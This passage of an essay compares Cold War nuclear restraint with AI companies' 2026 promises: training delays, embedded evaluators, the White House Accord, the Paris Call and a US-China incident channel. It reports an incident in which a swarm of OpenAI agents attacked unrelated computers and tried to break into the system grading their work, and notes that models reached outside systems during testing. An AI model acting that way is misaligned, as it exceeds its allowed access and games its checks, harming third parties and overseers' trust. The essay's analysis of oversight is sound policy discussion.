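Bush had reason to act quickly because Soviet tactical weapons were spread across several republics and a failed coup in August had shown how weak the central government was. A treaty might have taken years, and the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after he acted.

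The United States gave up little that it still wanted. Its nuclear artillery had a range of a few dozen kilometres at most and was meant to stop an invasion through Germany, which had since reunited inside NATO. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance that would have invaded, had dissolved in July.

Allied governments could see American weapons leaving their bases, but satellites were little help in tracking the warheads after that. The smallest American nuclear shell was 155 millimetres wide and weighed about as much as a person.

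The United States has kept its side of the exchange better than Russia has. Russia still has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads, by most outside estimates, and American officials have accused it of not carrying out everything it promised. Its generals had more use for such weapons as its conventional forces weakened in the 1990s. Soviet and Russian tactical weapons had left Belarus by 1992, but in 2023 Russia announced that it was moving some back.

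### The norm against using nuclear weapons

Since 1945, nuclear powers have accepted stalemate or defeat without using their nuclear weapons. The United States did so in Korea and Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. None of their opponents in these wars had nuclear weapons.

A breach of the norm against using nuclear weapons would be unmistakable. Thomas Schelling thought much of the norm's strength came from this simplicity, because rivals can recognise a limit of "no nuclear weapons" without negotiating, whereas with "only small ones" they would argue about how small.

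Scholars disagree about why the norm against using nuclear weapons has lasted. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that it has become a taboo, and that leaders who considered using the bomb felt moral and political constraints beyond any fear of retaliation. Others argue that leaders held back out of self-interest, because there were often few good targets and using the bomb would have set a dangerous precedent. In a survey published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that most Americans would approve of a nuclear strike killing two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. That result is hard to reconcile with a strong taboo among the public, although people may approve of a strike in a survey that they would not order in office.

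The norm has never limited what states build. The superpowers accumulated tens of thousands of warheads while observing it.

These cases suggest that restraint lasts when the party holding back has little use for what it gives up, or when everyone would notice a breach. The 1991 pledges met the first condition, at least for the United States, and the norm against use meets the second. The moratorium met neither condition once Soviet leaders wanted to test and could prepare in secret. Three cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and the Cold War ended during the period they cover.

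In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for starting such restraint. One side announces a small step, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to reciprocate. If the other side does, the first side goes further. The first step has to be small enough that the side taking it remains safe if nobody responds. The pledges of 1991 roughly followed this pattern, and so do some of the AI promises of 2026.

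### Amodei's case for pacing

Dario Amodei had argued that even a substantial slowdown in AI was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on, but he changed his position in September 2026. He still thinks the pause some people demanded in 2023 made little sense, since the models of the time could not deceive anyone competently or act coherently in the world. Slowing down to study their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that present models are worth studying.

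Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task, tried to break into the system that graded their work, and sacrificed individual agents so the group would succeed. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he thinks a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could have caused a catastrophe. He says similar, less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

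The essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

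Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The second is difficult because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, which did not apply to the United States and the Soviet Union when they agreed to build fewer missiles. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

Eleven weeks later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no test for reaching that conclusion.

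### The speed limit and the delay

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve the capabilities of later models, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company calls the delay experimental. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh notes in *AI* (2026), citing Reuters.

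An invented example shows how much a wait would slow a company down. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 20 percent faster than the old one, which they go on using during the wait. Measured in days of work at the old pace, they lose:

14-day wait: 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days

90-day wait: 90 × 0.2 = 18 days

If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose 14 and 90 days instead. The wait therefore sets research back only a little while AI speeds it up modestly, and much more if research begins to accelerate out of control, which is when slowing it would be most useful. The wait also limits how often one model can help build the next. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only four rounds of improvement a year. A 14-day wait would allow 26, a loose limit for a process that Amodei fears could outpace human understanding.

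The rule has gaps. It applies only to research on capabilities, but much research improves both capability and safety. It also depends on whether a model advances the frontier, which Anthropic currently decides for itself.

Anthropic has also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better protect its model weights and to improve its alignment work, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. Training will now start in January, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026). Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company says it will wait longer if necessary.

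The delay is the clearest sacrifice any AI company has made in these promises, because it postpones a specific project. But Anthropic's researchers keep working and its chips stay in use during the delay. If training efficiency triples each year, the rate used earlier, methods improve by about 13 percent in six weeks, so a run that starts in January could get more out of the same chips than one that started in November.

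Most of the other promises of autumn 2026 leave capability alone:

| Measure | Announced | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | 30 November | Limits capability, for at least six weeks |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 30 November | Limits how fast capability can grow |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | October and November | Share information with outsiders |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September | Calls for safeguards |
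| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November | Calls for some safeguards and shares information |
| US-China channel for AI incidents | 26 September | Only shares information |

OpenAI's proposal to limit capability by perplexity would belong with the first two measures if companies adopted it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October the company gave six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. It compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

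OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an organisation to delay its report.

These people can see much of what was hidden in 1961, when a government could spend weeks preparing to break its promise. Someone working in a company's offices may notice engineers preparing for a training run the company said it had postponed. METR also works inside both companies, so it can compare what they do.

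An evaluator cannot stop a training run, and redactions can remove evidence that outsiders need, as happened when METR estimated how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. A request to delay a report on last year's practices may be harmless, but if the report concerns a model the company is about to use, the public could learn of a problem too late to object.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, rejects the comparison with banks. He points out that the government requires bank supervisors and that their findings can lead to large fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn similar salaries from Anthropic's investors, they are not independent, and if they earn a fifth as much, many will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. Karpf's closest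 comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority METR has.

A public body could solve the problem of pay fairly simply by funding the evaluators with a levy on all frontier companies. Giving them authority is harder without a law. Amodei proposes to make embedded evaluators a legal requirement, which would bring them closer to bank examiners, but until Congress acts, Anthropic can dismiss them.

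### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had told federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Several of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had gained access to outside computer systems during testing.

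Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after release. A separate internal team checks that those controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives reports from all three layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems reported.

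On paper this is a respectable system, and it is good that it covers training, since many rules begin only when a company releases a model. But three of the four layers belong to the company. The Accord sets no level of risk at which a company must stop, so a developer could follow it fully and still train a model of any size. It also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

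The people who signed the Accord disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told journalists it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text does not rule out later laws. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. If that is right, the Accord's weak point is the step between a safety team's finding and a decision to act on it. The board committee should help, provided its members are willing to overrule the executives.

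Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

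The phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when to keep the promise, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken it. The alerts could be more useful than the promise, because if one company discovers that its agents have found a way out of a testing environment, the others can look for the same weakness before their own agents find it. However, a company that reports an embarrassing incident takes a risk that its silent competitors avoid. The arrangement would work better if every frontier developer belonged to it and had to report incidents.

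### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York beforehand, and American officials had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries would also exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, noted that the Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details. It also mentioned a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

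Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, would judge the channel between the two countries as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, which reduces the risk of accidental escalation. She says it is not arms control. The channel does not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between them, and it has no means of verification or enforcement.

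The closest nuclear precedent is probably a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They could use the hotline they had opened in 1963 to do so.

The OpenAI incident shows why such a call could matter. If a swarm of American agents began attacking Chinese power companies, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States had ordered it. A call explaining that a company had lost control of its agents, with instructions for recognising and blocking them, might prevent retaliation. A government that had ordered the attack could say the same thing, so the message would need technical details that Chinese officials could check.

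A channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. AI incidents may be easier to discuss, since an out-of-control system embarrasses and endangers both countries. The summit produced no major breakthrough, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that analysts valued the working groups it created. Officials who have handled a few minor incidents together will at least know whom to call about a serious one.

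### Can companies police themselves?

Karpf's broader complaint is that Amodei trusts the AI industry to regulate itself. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that all of the proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the government to require of others. He adds that Anthropic can revise the proposals whenever they become inconvenient. He would rather regulators used the powers they already have, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could hold AI companies liable much more aggressively.

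Karpf was writing in September, and the November essay answers part of the complaint. Amodei warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, as Stanton reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). He also wants federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) quotes Amodei as adding that a company that complied with the new rules should still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. A company that only wanted rules to shield it from lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for that.

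Anthropic would still gain an advantage if the law copied its habits, but a requirement can be good even if it helps the company that proposed it. Legislators would do better to ask what Anthropic's list leaves out. The criticism is stronger there, because the company proposes to slow down without naming a capability level at which it would stop.

### Rivals who do not follow

Lotz quotes Amodei's remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about 70 percent of a two-month lead, or about a third of a four-month lead. If the leading company delayed several times in a row and its competitors did not delay in response, another company would move ahead. The same models would then arrive slightly later, from a developer that had shown less interest in waiting.

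Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic recognised this problem when it raised the idea of a global pause. Anthropic cited agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, and said the leading companies would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down.

Amodei's main reply is what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. This may well explain why evaluators soon appeared at OpenAI too. It is a less convincing account of how a delay would spread, because losing six weeks of progress on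 its main project is a far greater sacrifice for a company than giving an evaluator a desk. According to Karpf, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay, but it is much easier for them to welcome a proposal than to postpone a training run.

Mowshowitz argues that by trying to lead, Anthropic gives its competitors a reason to hurry, and so encourages a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company that isn't ahead can still influence others, though less strongly. Mowshowitz takes the second concession as a reason not to lead. Anthropic would have to answer that its influence on safety outweighs the speed it adds, but nobody has measured either.

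China is a different kind of rival because it is not subject to American law. Amodei wants to keep restricting its access to chips while the two governments talk, and Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. However, Chinese models are only months behind, so American companies could perhaps delay once for six weeks without losing the lead, but not repeatedly unless China also slowed or chip controls held it back further.

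### A forgone warhead and forgone revenue

One more warhead would have added about 0.03 percent to the American stockpile in 2023, and not building it would have saved money. A government can keep a promise to forgo such a small addition for decades with little thought.

A company that holds back an AI model loses sales. If a six-week delay postponed all of Anthropic's growth, and its annualized revenue was otherwise growing by $10 billion a month, as in October, the company would lose about $14 billion in sales over the following year. The actual loss must be lower, because existing models would keep attracting customers, though some customers who left for a rival would not come back. The company faces the same decision with every new model. In this respect, a promise to delay AI resembles the test moratorium more than the withdrawals of 1991, because the party making it still wants what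 it has given up.

Sceptics therefore doubt that companies mean what they promise. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted by Scientific American, does not think Anthropic's talk of a pause was genuine and believes Amodei wants to go "full speed ahead". Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public on 19 November. When Anthropic announced the training delay eleven days later, its shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading, according to Parekh. One morning's prices are weak evidence, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. They may have thought a reputation for caution would win customers or help Anthropic shape the coming legislation.

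Amodei replies that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, finds that it does this sometimes but not always. Outsiders can rarely tell whether it has, because they cannot know what the company would otherwise have earned.

While a promise of restraint lasts, the motive behind it matters less than either side of this argument supposes. If a company delays a training run until January, the delay is the same whether the company was worried about its weights or its reputation. Bush's motives in 1991 were also mixed, but the United States still withdrew its nuclear artillery shells from Europe. Motive becomes important when circumstances change, because a company that slows down while caution is good for business is likely to speed up when it is not. A law would help by applying the delay to competitors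 as well, so that a cautious company would lose fewer customers to them.

### A test for promises of restraint

Anyone judging a new promise, from a government or a company, can put three questions to it:

1. **What is forgone?** The answer should be something the party would otherwise have done, with a date or a quantity attached. Anthropic's postponed training run qualifies. The White House Accord does not, because a company can sign it and go on with every project it had planned.
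2. **Who can check?** It should be someone whom the party does not pay and cannot silence, and who can see preparations as well as the breach itself. METR's staff at Anthropic probably see enough, but the company can redact what they write and end their access. Nobody has this role for the US-China channel, where each government decides which incidents to report.
3. **What ends it?** A promise may run until a fixed date, until a rival breaks a matching promise, or until the party changes its mind. The last is the weakest, and most of the AI promises of 2026 are of that kind. It becomes safer if the party must give public notice that is longer than the time it needs to act. In 1961 the world had about two days' warning of the first Soviet test, after weeks of secret preparation. A company that promised 90 days' notice before ending a delay would give its competitors and its government time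 to respond before training began.
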